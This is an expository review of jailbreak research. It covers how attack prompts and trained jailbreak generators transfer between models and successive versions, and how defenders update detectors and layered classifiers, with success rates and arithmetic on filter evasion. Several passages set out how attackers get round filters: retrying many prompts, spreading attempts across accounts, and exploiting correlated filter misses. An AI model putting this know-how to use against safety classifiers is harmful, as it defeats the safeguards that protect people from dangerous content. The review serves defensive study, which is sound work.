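Language models learn from similar text, so they may sort inputs in similar ways. If a rewording leads one model to treat a harmful request as harmless, another model that sorts inputs in the same way may make the same mistake. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

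Angell and colleagues separately measured how similar the models were, using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and prompts that the model treats as alike have representations that are close together. For each prompt, they found the 100 nearest others in each model. Two models count as similar if these sets overlap. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure does not simply reflect which models refuse the same things.

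The researchers then checked whether a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured strength by the prompt's average score from a judge, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of its ten answers scored 0.5 or more. They tested every pair of models in both directions, for a total of 380 comparisons. The predictions were never poor when two models were very similar. They were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The link was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

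These predictions are about which prompts carry over, not how many. They are based on the chance that a prompt that worked on the second model had scored higher on the first model than a prompt that failed on the second. That chance could be high for two well-defended models even if very few prompts worked on either.

Similar models often come from the same company and have had similar safety training, which could explain the correlation on its own. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, by training one model to imitate a model from another family on harmless requests. In the largest of three such experiments, the overlap between neighbours rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. Three pairs is a small sample, but changing the similarity directly gives better evidence of a cause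 than correlations alone.

### Attacks on text and attacks on internal numbers

Gupta and colleagues explain why text can transfer when other kinds of attack don't. They consider a simplified network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then takes a weighted sum of it:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network can compute exactly the same outputs as the first with its representation rotated by a matrix Q and its weights rotated to match. Any change to the input x then has the same effect on both networks. But a change δ made directly to the representation has an effect of w · δ in the first network and w · (Qδ) in the second, and if the rotation is random, these two numbers are almost unrelated. For the strongest attack of a given size on a representation of H numbers, the average size of the effect on the second network is only about √(2/(πH)) of that on the first. With H at 4,096,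 a common value for models with 7 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 per cent, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

Their experiments on language models are consistent with this. Attacks that enter the model as raw numbers in place of words mostly failed on independently developed models. They worked much better among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, which shared a starting point and had at most a little further training. Many attacks did as well on another version as on the one they were made for. The 13 versions had nearly identical representations, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

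Gupta's and Angell's papers are compatible, even though text attacks depend on the representation in Angell's argument and not in Gupta's. Angell's similarity measure is based only on which prompts are neighbours. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so Gupta's two rotated networks would count as perfectly similar.

A generator writes its prompts as text, and text prompts can transfer between models. Gupta's experiment with 13 related versions suggests that they may also work on a successor, if the developer made it by lightly retraining the old model. If attacks made of raw numbers, which are fragile, survive such retraining, text prompts probably do too. However, nobody in that experiment trained a version to resist the attack, and a developer who has seen a generator's prompts can train the next version to resist them.

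### Predicting which models share a weakness

Outsiders cannot inspect the representations of most commercial models, so *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares models by their answers. The researchers sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and converted each answer into numbers that reflect its meaning. They then placed two models close together on a map if their answers were alike on average. They call this map a behavioral geometry.

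The map is good at predicting how vulnerable a model is overall. Helm and colleagues combined a new model's position with its results on 50 prompts, and from this they could pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models almost as well as with the full set of 2,622. (Their score was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they found all of these models with no false alarms.)

Defences also carried over better between neighbours on the map when a keyword judge scored the attacks, but there was hardly any difference when a language model did. Helm and colleagues placed a single example of a refused attack before the user's prompt, choosing the best example separately for each of 23 models. With the keyword judge, the attack success rate fell by 32.7 percentage points when a model borrowed the example from its nearest neighbour, compared with 28.6 when it borrowed from a model by the same provider. With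 the language model as judge, the falls were 22.1 and 21.2 points.

None of this shows that neighbours on the map are vulnerable to the same prompts, which is what matters for a generator. Two models that each give violating answers to 40 out of 100 prompts could fail on the same 40 or on two completely different sets. Harmless prompts also predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the map captures a model's general caution rather than its specific weaknesses.

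Helm and colleagues could test this with the answers they already have, by checking whether neighbouring models on their map fail on the same prompts more often than distant models that are equally vulnerable overall. Without that test, the map can help an evaluator choose a varied set of models to try a generator on, but it can't replace trying the generator on them. A model's place on the map can also change with its system prompt. When they gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, its attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 per cent.

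### The same prompts on three versions of Llama

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used nine automated methods to prepare jailbreak prompts on Vicuna, then sent them to seven other models. They also tried three popular human-written prompts. Three of the seven models were successive versions of Llama, which Meta released between July 2023 and July 2024. The experiment is therefore a rough test of how well attacks work on later versions of a model, although they designed it to measure transfer between models.

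The table gives attack success rates for some of the methods, with one answer per request.

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no jailbreak | 52% | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Human-written prompts, average of three | 93% | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| LAA | 100% | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 39% | 30% | 29% |
| GCG | 87% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| AdvPrompter | 58% | 27% | 24% | 28% |
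| Average of the nine automated methods | 79% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The human-written prompts were weak on Llama 2 and counterproductive on Llama 3, which answered 39 per cent of the requests when asked plainly and almost none with a popular jailbreak attached. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had learned to detect both harmful requests and unusual features of jailbreak prompts.

The automated prompts lost most of their effectiveness between Vicuna and Llama, but on average they were no less effective on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 2. LAA did better on the newer versions. This is little help to an attacker, because most of these success rates are below the rate for plain requests.

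The choice of requests explains part of this. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised this set of 160 for including harmless requests, and a jailbreak scores lower if it makes a model refuse one of those. On requests about illegal activities, the automated prompts raised the average success rate over the seven models from 3 to 24 per cent, but the rates on the three Llama versions were only 0, 6 and 11 per cent, in order of release.

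AdvPrompter is the only trained generator among the nine methods. On Vicuna, it succeeded only slightly more often than plain requests, so its success rate could not fall much on other models. Chu and colleagues built it on a very small language model and allowed it one prompt per request, which removes a generator's main advantage, the ability to try many prompts. ArrAttack had that ability and did far better when Li and colleagues moved it from Llama-2 to GPT-4.

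### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

Chu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024. During that period, on February 16, OpenAI switched the general GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version, and the success rates of every attack tested except PAIR began to decline. The human-written prompts and most of the methods that hide a request by encoding or translating it lost most of their effect. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP held fairly steady.

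Those three methods write new prompts and use feedback on the answers to improve them. Chu and colleagues do not state whether they reran the methods on each date. If they did, the attacks could have adjusted to each new version, and the stability they measured applies to refitted attacks.

Liao and Sun provide better evidence about a frozen generator. Their generator, AmpleGCG, did better on the newer of the same two versions of GPT-3.5, so the update that disabled the popular prompts did not stop AmpleGCG's gibberish. OpenAI could have collected the popular prompts from public websites, but it released the newer version before Liao and Sun published AmpleGCG. Their comparison therefore covers only the easier case for an attacker, in which the developer has not seen the generator.

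GPT-4 looked more stable in the fortnightly tests, with only slight declines for two attacks. But the name "GPT-4" referred to the June 2023 version throughout, so the tests provide little evidence about how attacks fare after an update.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, compared dated versions directly, in a study that they later extended to newer models. They used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, and found no steady improvement:

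- Of three versions of GPT-3.5, the one from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks best, and its successor of January 2024 was weaker.
- GPT-4 resisted all three attacks best in its version of January 2024. The version of April 2024 was the weakest of the four against GPTFuzz.
- GPT-4o did improve, and its version of November 2024 was generally the most resistant.
- The small chat version of Llama 3 did worse than that of Llama 2 against GPTFuzz but better against PAIR and TAP.

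An evaluator who tried only one attack could therefore have ranked either Llama version above the other, depending on the attack. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly, but those tests measured text-classification errors rather than jailbreaks.

Some resistance to jailbreaks may also come from poor performance. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the best of the three at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at classification, where it often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems harmed its other abilities. It might also have resisted jailbreaks because it was bad at following instructions in general. If so, an update that improved the model's general competence could make an old attack work again.

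### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Developers have since replaced all these GPT models, and the defences around the leading systems have changed a great deal. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent commercial models for FAR.AI, a research organisation, in June and July 2026. They combined 67 common jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced tester. They did not adapt the attacks to individual models.

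Under this definition, a jailbreak is universal if its success rate is above 75 per cent in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It therefore only has to work across requests within a single domain.

On Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Timm and colleagues found no universal attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These four results can't show whether attacks become less effective on later versions, because none were universal on the earlier ones.

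Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was similar or higher on the newer version, and the random attacks produced more of them overall. A generator aimed at Grok might therefore have stopped working on biological requests after the update while working just as well on the rest. An average over all five domains could have hidden this difference.

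The fall from ten to zero may exaggerate the improvement, because Timm and colleagues count only jailbreaks whose success rate is above a threshold. Ten jailbreaks that each succeed on 78 per cent of biological requests would all disappear from the count if their rates fell to 72 per cent. The count is also uncertain because the automated judge missed about a quarter of the successes identified by human labellers, and a third of those in biology, its worst domain. Timm and colleagues checked the judge on answers from Grok 4.3 but not from Grok 4.5, so its accuracy may have differed between the two. They also allowed longer answers in the later test, but this probably mattered little because the old limit had cut off fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers.

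Timm and colleagues compare the number of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 but don't track individual ones. The counts therefore don't show whether Grok 4.5 has the same weaknesses as Grok 4.3 or new ones in their place. Only 115 of the expert's 500 attacks were not universal on Grok 4.5, so if more than 115 were universal on Grok 4.3, at least some of those must have carried over. A list of the attacks that were universal on each version would show which ones did.

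For their attacks, Timm and colleagues took ideas from public sources but rarely copied the exact wording, because they expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts. They think prompts transfer through their mechanism rather than their wording. The histories of GPT-3.5 and Llama support this view, since the popular wordings failed first on both. A generator has an advantage because it keeps writing new wordings, but it can use only the mechanisms it learned in training. On the Claude and GPT models, 1,500 combinations of well-known mechanisms produced no universal jailbreak.

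### What a frozen generator can expect from a successor

A generator is most likely to keep working when the new model is the old one with some further training and the developer has not seen the generator's prompts. Under these conditions, it may well remain mostly effective. Gupta's related Llama versions meet both conditions. AmpleGCG's results on GPT-3.5 meet at least the second, and the success rate there went up.

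If the developer has trained the successor on similar attacks or put new classifiers around it, the generator could stop working in some or all domains. None of the works cited here measures how much effectiveness a trained generator would lose. The contrast between Grok and Claude suggests that the loss depends heavily on the company, so a general forecast for "the next version" would be of little use.

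The evidence lacks a test of one trained generator, frozen on a known date, against later versions of its target. Open models would make this fairly easy. Li and colleagues trained an ArrAttack generator on Llama-2, and Meta has since released several successors whose files anyone can keep. An evaluator should keep the rest of the test the same and record the result for each request, which would show whether a successor blocked attacks on some topics completely or made them somewhat harder for every request.

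Training a second generator on the new version would help to explain any decline in the first one's success rate. Suppose the old generator succeeds on 90 of 100 requests with the old version and on 45 with the new version. If the new generator also succeeds on only 45, the new version is probably harder to jailbreak by this method. If it succeeds on 90, the method still works and only the old generator is out of date.

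## How defences are updated against new attacks

A developer who discovers a new attack can train a defence on it. How long a frozen generator keeps working therefore depends on how soon the developer notices its prompts and whether training on some of them also stops the rest. Researchers have mostly studied such training with separate classifiers.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built a dataset that shows how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks were collected mainly from online forums.

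The other 3,000 jailbreaks come from a simulation. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits from archived copies of the website that ranked them by votes. About half the draws imitate novices, who choose popular exploits, and the rest imitate experienced users, who choose the exploits gaining votes fastest. The researchers added a different harmful question to each exploit.

These 3,000 prompts reuse only 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average. A detector trained on one of them is likely to receive it again in almost the same words. The dataset is therefore a reasonable record of how people shared jailbreaks in 2023, but a poor match for a generator's output, which is rarely repetitive.

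To measure drift, Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but on a large service this would cost too much. Piet and colleagues tested a cheaper method called self-training:

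1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels the next week's prompts.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data, treats the labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector that was never retrained missed 4.2 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-trained detector missed 0.3 per cent. Retraining every week with correct human labels did no better than self-training.

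Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Most new exploits were similar enough to older ones for the detector to label them correctly, and training on those labels let the next version recognise prompts that differed slightly more from the originals.

Self-training also needs enough human labels at the start. When the self-trained detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, it missed 2.5 per cent of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 3.7 per cent with retraining every two months, while a detector that was never retrained missed 2.0 per cent. These figures come from single runs and the differences are small, but they suggest that a detector can get worse by training on its own wrong labels. When retrained on human labels, the detector missed no more than 0.3 per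 cent on either schedule.

### When the attack is wholly new

Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among prompts that had obtained a harmful answer, it caught 14 per cent of GCG's and 10 per cent of AutoDAN's.

Further self-training would probably not fix this, and could make it worse. The detector flagged 12 per cent of the 1,200 GCG prompts, so it would have labelled more than 1,050 of them as harmless. The next round of training would then have used those prompts as examples of what to let through. Piet and colleagues did not run that round, so its effect is unknown.

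They designed a second method, active monitoring, for attacks of this kind. It looks at what a prompt does and ignores how the prompt is worded:

1. An automatic filter picks out prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates each prompt into its exploit and its harmful question.
3. The system attaches the exploit to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

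Counting kinds of harm, rather than harmful answers, avoids overestimating how broadly an exploit works. Some long prompts produce the same harmful answer whatever question the system attaches, so ten harmful answers would not prove that the exploit works on other requests.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, active monitoring missed 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer. It missed 18.5 per cent of all attempts, including some that had not obtained one. On the two new attacks, it caught 79 per cent of the successful GCG prompts and 51 per cent of the successful AutoDAN prompts, far more than the self-trained detector did.

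Active monitoring would probably do worse against a generator like ArrAttack, which rewrites the whole request. The system may find no separate exploit to extract, and a prompt written for one question may not work with another. Piet and colleagues say their method misses such single-purpose prompts. AmpleGCG's strings should be easier to isolate, but the language model used to isolate exploits often failed on nonsensical text.

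### A million requests a day

About one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak. On a real service the share is probably much lower. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks that would each obtain a harmful answer. If the rates measured by Piet and colleagues held, a typical day would look like this:

| Method and false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
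|---|---|---|---|
| Detector never retrained, 0.1% | 958 | 42 | 999 |
| Self-trained detector, 0.1% | 997 | 3 | 999 |
| Self-trained detector, 1% | 998 | 2 | 9,990 |
| Active monitoring, 1% | 959 | 41 | 9,990 |

About half of the self-trained detector's alarms are false even when its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. Raising the rate to 1 per cent catches one more jailbreak a day but flags about 9,000 more harmless requests. Active monitoring produces roughly ten false reports for every real one. At a minute each, reading all the reports would take an analyst about 180 hours a day.

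The false alarms are also a problem for self-training. In the dataset, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 of the prompts the detector labels as jailbreaks are harmless. In this example about half are harmless, so the next detector would learn from much less accurate labels. Piet and colleagues did not test self-training with such a small share of jailbreaks.

A low miss rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If a detector has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of missing each of a generator's prompts, and the attacker tries 200 prompts per request, at least one will get past the detector for 45 per cent of requests. With a miss rate of 4.2 per cent, this will happen for nearly every request. The target model may still refuse those prompts. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because prompts in the same style may well be caught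 or missed together. In that case, the detector would catch nearly all of a generator's output or very little of it.

The measured rates come from conditions that favour the detector. The jailbreaks were single messages that people wrote in 2023 without tailoring them to the detector, and none came from a trained generator.

### Learning from one example

A defender who has seen only a few prompts from a new attack can use a language model to write more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six kinds of attack, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and Crescendo. They attacked three models, each with a classifier that read the prompt first. For each kind of attack, a language model used the few successful prompts they had observed to write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless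 requests.

Retrained after one example of each kind of attack, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6 per cent on unseen variants, such as a different cipher or extra misspellings. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

Averaged over the familiar kinds of attack and the variants, attacks on the retrained system succeeded 12 per cent of the time without the imitations and about 1.3 per cent of the time with 1,000 imitations per kind. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules worked well on familiar prompts but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained system did.

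A generator with a recognisable style is vulnerable to this method because the defender doesn't need a copy of the generator or a large sample of its output. One leaked prompt might be enough if the imitations cover most of what the generator can write. That is less likely for a generator that has learned many ways to disguise a request, since one prompt may reveal only one of them. Peng and colleagues also chose their variants in advance, so the experiment does not show how well the classifier would perform against an attacker who had seen it work.

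Someone has to find an example of a new attack before developers can update the defence against it. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response is most useful when misuse takes many exchanges, because the developer can step in before much harm is done. If a single answer could do great damage, the update might come too late.

### Updates within a day

Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, has used a more automated system since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Sangfor, describe the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. When the classifier misses a new kind of attack, staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts in the same style, half of them harmful and half harmless, and the company retrains the classifier.

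The harmless half of the training data keeps the classifier from learning to block every prompt in a given style. In a test on role-play prompts, the original classifier caught 97 per cent of the harmful ones but also flagged 67 per cent of the harmless ones. The updated classifier caught 98 per cent and flagged fewer than 2 per cent. A defender who trained only on a generator's attacks could end up with a classifier that also flags many harmless prompts, especially with ArrAttack, whose prompts read much like ordinary requests.

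An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did all the work. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the language models wrote poor examples. The company produced these figures itself, using its own pass mark. The 16 to 24 hours exclude any time before the attack was noticed.

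Ming and colleagues report the classifier's F1 score after each update, which shows how far training on one style of attack helps with another. F1 falls when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. On a new attack that disguised requests with mathematical symbols, the classifier scored 58 at the start and 69 after five updates for other threats, two of which were also new styles of jailbreak. The sixth update, aimed at the mathematical disguise, raised the score to 97.

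That update also helped against LogicBreak, a published attack of the same type whose prompts were not in the training data, raising the score from 77 to 92. So an update seems to work against a whole style of attack, including other people's versions of it, but much less against a different style. If this holds for generators, a frozen one could keep working through many updates, then lose most of its effect within a day once a defender trained on its prompts or similar ones.

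Sangfor's staff still confirm each threat by hand, partly to stop attackers from feeding misleading examples into the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that automatically triggers its own update when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six of Sangfor's new threats, the trigger never fired on two, both forms of misinformation in ordinary language, but it fired on all three new styles of jailbreak. A generator that writes ordinary-looking prose might avoid such a trigger, but nobody appears to have tested this.

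### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can also search for new attacks before anyone else uses them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained two models, an attacker and a defender, against each other. The attacker started with strategies from ten published papers, tried them on harmful requests and was trained on the attempts that succeeded. The defender, which other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks, was then trained to refuse the prompts that had got past it. Wang and colleagues ran this cycle twice.

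The attacker is a jailbreak generator, so the experiment includes the harshest test of a frozen generator, which is to face a defence built from its own output. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker eight tries at each of 100 new requests. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded on 73 per cent of requests against the original defender and 4 per cent against the retrained one.

The attacker still succeeded on 57 per cent against a second hardened model that had not been trained on the attacker's prompts, so the prompts failed only against the model whose developers had collected them.

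The 4 per cent success rate after the update would probably be higher with more tries. If every request were equally hard, the update would have cut the chance of success per try from about 15 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At that lower rate, 200 tries, the number ArrAttack had on Llama-2, would still succeed on about 64 per cent of requests. The real figure would almost certainly be lower because some requests are harder than others, but a test with eight tries can't show that a generator has stopped working for an attacker who makes many more.

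The first update did little against Simple Adaptive Attack, an attack from outside the experiment. Its success rate was 100 per cent against the original defender, 96 per cent after the first update and 38 per cent after the second, as scored by a rule-based judge. When a language model was the judge, most of the attacks on the original defender had failed, so the 100 per cent figure may be far too high. But the small change after the first update fits Sangfor's experience that training on one style of attack gave limited protection against others.

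Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round but less than 5 per cent in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions became the most common. Even after retraining, the attacker succeeded on only 9 per cent of requests. After a second update to the defender, it succeeded on 7 per cent, but with 100 requests that difference could easily be chance.

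These updates left the defender's average score on a set of general tests at about 56 per cent, but lowered its mathematics score from 75 to 68 per cent and raised one of its two programming scores from 29 to 43.

*DARWIN* (2026) applies the same idea to a separate classifier, which trains continuously on prompts from an attacker that keeps changing. The classifier caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe examples across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison. That figure does not include false alarms. The benchmark results also do not show how the classifier would perform against a generator that was not part of its training, which is what a defender facing an unfamiliar generator needs to know.

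### Recognising an unfamiliar style

Most of these methods depend on someone noticing that a new attack is in use. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect this from a run of attack prompts. Their system compares the target model's representation of each new prompt with its representations of prompts from every known attack method. For each method, it calculates

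p = (1 + m) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of stored prompts from that method and m is how many of them are at least as unusual for the method as the new prompt. With 99 stored prompts, a new prompt more unusual than any of them gets a p of 0.01, which is evidence that it came from somewhere else.

A single unusual prompt is weak evidence of a new attack method, so the system averages −log p over the latest ten prompts, separately for each known method. The lowest average belongs to the known method that best fits those prompts. If this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the system reports a new method. Switching from one known method to another should therefore not trigger a report, except perhaps briefly while the latest ten prompts include both.

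Qian and colleagues tested the system on 11 attack methods and four target models, each time treating one method as unknown. Each test sequence had 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from the unknown one. The system detected the change in 46 per cent of sequences, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole sequence detected it in 65 per cent. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that contained a single known method.

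Across the 11 methods, the detection rate had a 0.98 correlation with how different the new method was from the nearest known one. A generator with an unusual style would therefore be easier to identify as new, while one that closely resembled an older attack might never be flagged. Failing to flag the similar one may matter less, because a classifier trained on the older attack has a better chance of blocking it. Defenders would have more difficulty with a generator that is different enough to get past the classifier but too similar to known attacks to look new.

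Qian and colleagues also tested how much the alarm would add to Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, by replaying 1,729 attacks that had succeeded against Llama-2. The classifier alone blocked 30 per cent of them. Adding the alarm raised this to 37 per cent, or 40 per cent with the version that accumulates evidence, assuming that closer review stops every prompt sent to it.

The experiments used sequences made up entirely of attack prompts. A real service would first have to pick these out from ordinary requests and group them by attacker. A generator that needs 200 tries per request would leave plenty of evidence if they all came from one account. The pattern would be harder to find if the attacker spread the tries over many accounts or mixed them with prompts from older attacks. Qian and colleagues found that detection got worse, but did not fail completely, when known attacks kept interrupting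 the new one.

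## Whether combining defences stops a single generator

Li and colleagues tried ArrAttack against six defences, one at a time. Commercial systems usually run several at once. How well a generator would do against two defences together depends on how often the prompts that get past one also get past the other, which success rates against single defences don't measure.

### The arithmetic of two filters

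Suppose that two filters each let through 10 per cent of a generator's prompts. Together they let through 1 per cent if their failures are independent, and still 10 per cent if they miss exactly the same prompts. In general, when each filter has a miss rate of p, the share of prompts that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. With p at 10 per cent, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the share from 1 per cent to 3.7 per cent. The correlation can also be negative, if each filter is good at catching what the other misses, and the pair then does better than 1 per cent.

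Misses are likely to be somewhat correlated even between filters built by different teams, because some prompts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90 per cent of a generator's prompts are fairly obvious and each filter misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are subtle and each filter misses 55 per cent of those. Each filter then misses 10 per cent of all the prompts, and 3.25 per cent get past both. Over nine in ten of the prompts that get past both are subtle, so a third filter with the same miss rates would miss about half of them.

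Even independent filters may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying. If two independent filters each miss 10 per cent of the attacker's prompts, 1 per cent get past both. If the target answers all of those, an attacker with 200 tries per request succeeds on up to about 87 per cent of requests. Adding a third independent filter with the same miss rate would cut that figure to about 18 per cent, as would limiting the attacker to 20 tries per request.

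Combining filters can also increase false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless requests will together flag about 1 per cent if their errors are independent, and 0.5 per cent if they flag the same requests. Filters with independent errors therefore stop more attacks but also wrongly flag more requests from ordinary users.

All this assumes that the system blocks a prompt when either filter flags it. A developer can also block only when both do, which reverses the effect:

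| | Attacks let through, independent errors | Attacks let through, identical errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors | Harmless requests blocked, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 10% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |

Companies use the second rule to save money. A cheap filter reads everything and sends only suspicious cases to an expensive one, which makes the decision. An attack then needs to fool only one of the two, so the developer has to make the cheap filter flag very readily. A claim that a product has "two layers of filtering" could refer to either rule.

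### Anthropic's first classifiers

Much of the public evidence on layered filters comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

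Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

That prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from its training, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. Participants in the bounty programme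 had not attacked this version.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts while adding one layer at a time to the prototype:

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier let through about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues do not report how the output classifier does alone, so we can't tell whether the two fail independently. They do if the output classifier would also have let through about a quarter of all the attacks that beat safety training, but if it would have let through far fewer, the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

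The people who wrote these prompts faced the whole system, and many had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. That probably explains why even the model with no safeguards gave a violating answer only 16 per cent of the time. A generator trained on a model without classifiers would probably have a much higher success rate at first and a larger drop when a developer added them.

One reported attack at first seemed to have beaten the prototype completely. The classifiers had worked, but a software error sent the user up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A fault like this weakens a layer for every prompt, and nobody could predict it from the classifiers' miss rates.

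### When one classifier did better than two

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in this design. One classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the answer, and some attacks made each look harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

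Because this took more compute to run, they next tried a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier passes suspicious cases to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer. The probe therefore adds almost no compute. If it flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

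Paid testers attacked all four systems. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
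| Per 100,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Computing cost, first system = 100 | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The single exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the pair it replaced. Testers also found only one attack that got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, compared with four against the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how well a system resists attack, and the information available to each layer seems to matter more.

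Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It took 30 hours to find and did not produce answers to all eight questions. But the counts are so small that a result at least this good would turn up about one time in seven even if the final system were no stronger than the first. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through the series. The saving in computing is much better established than the gain in security.

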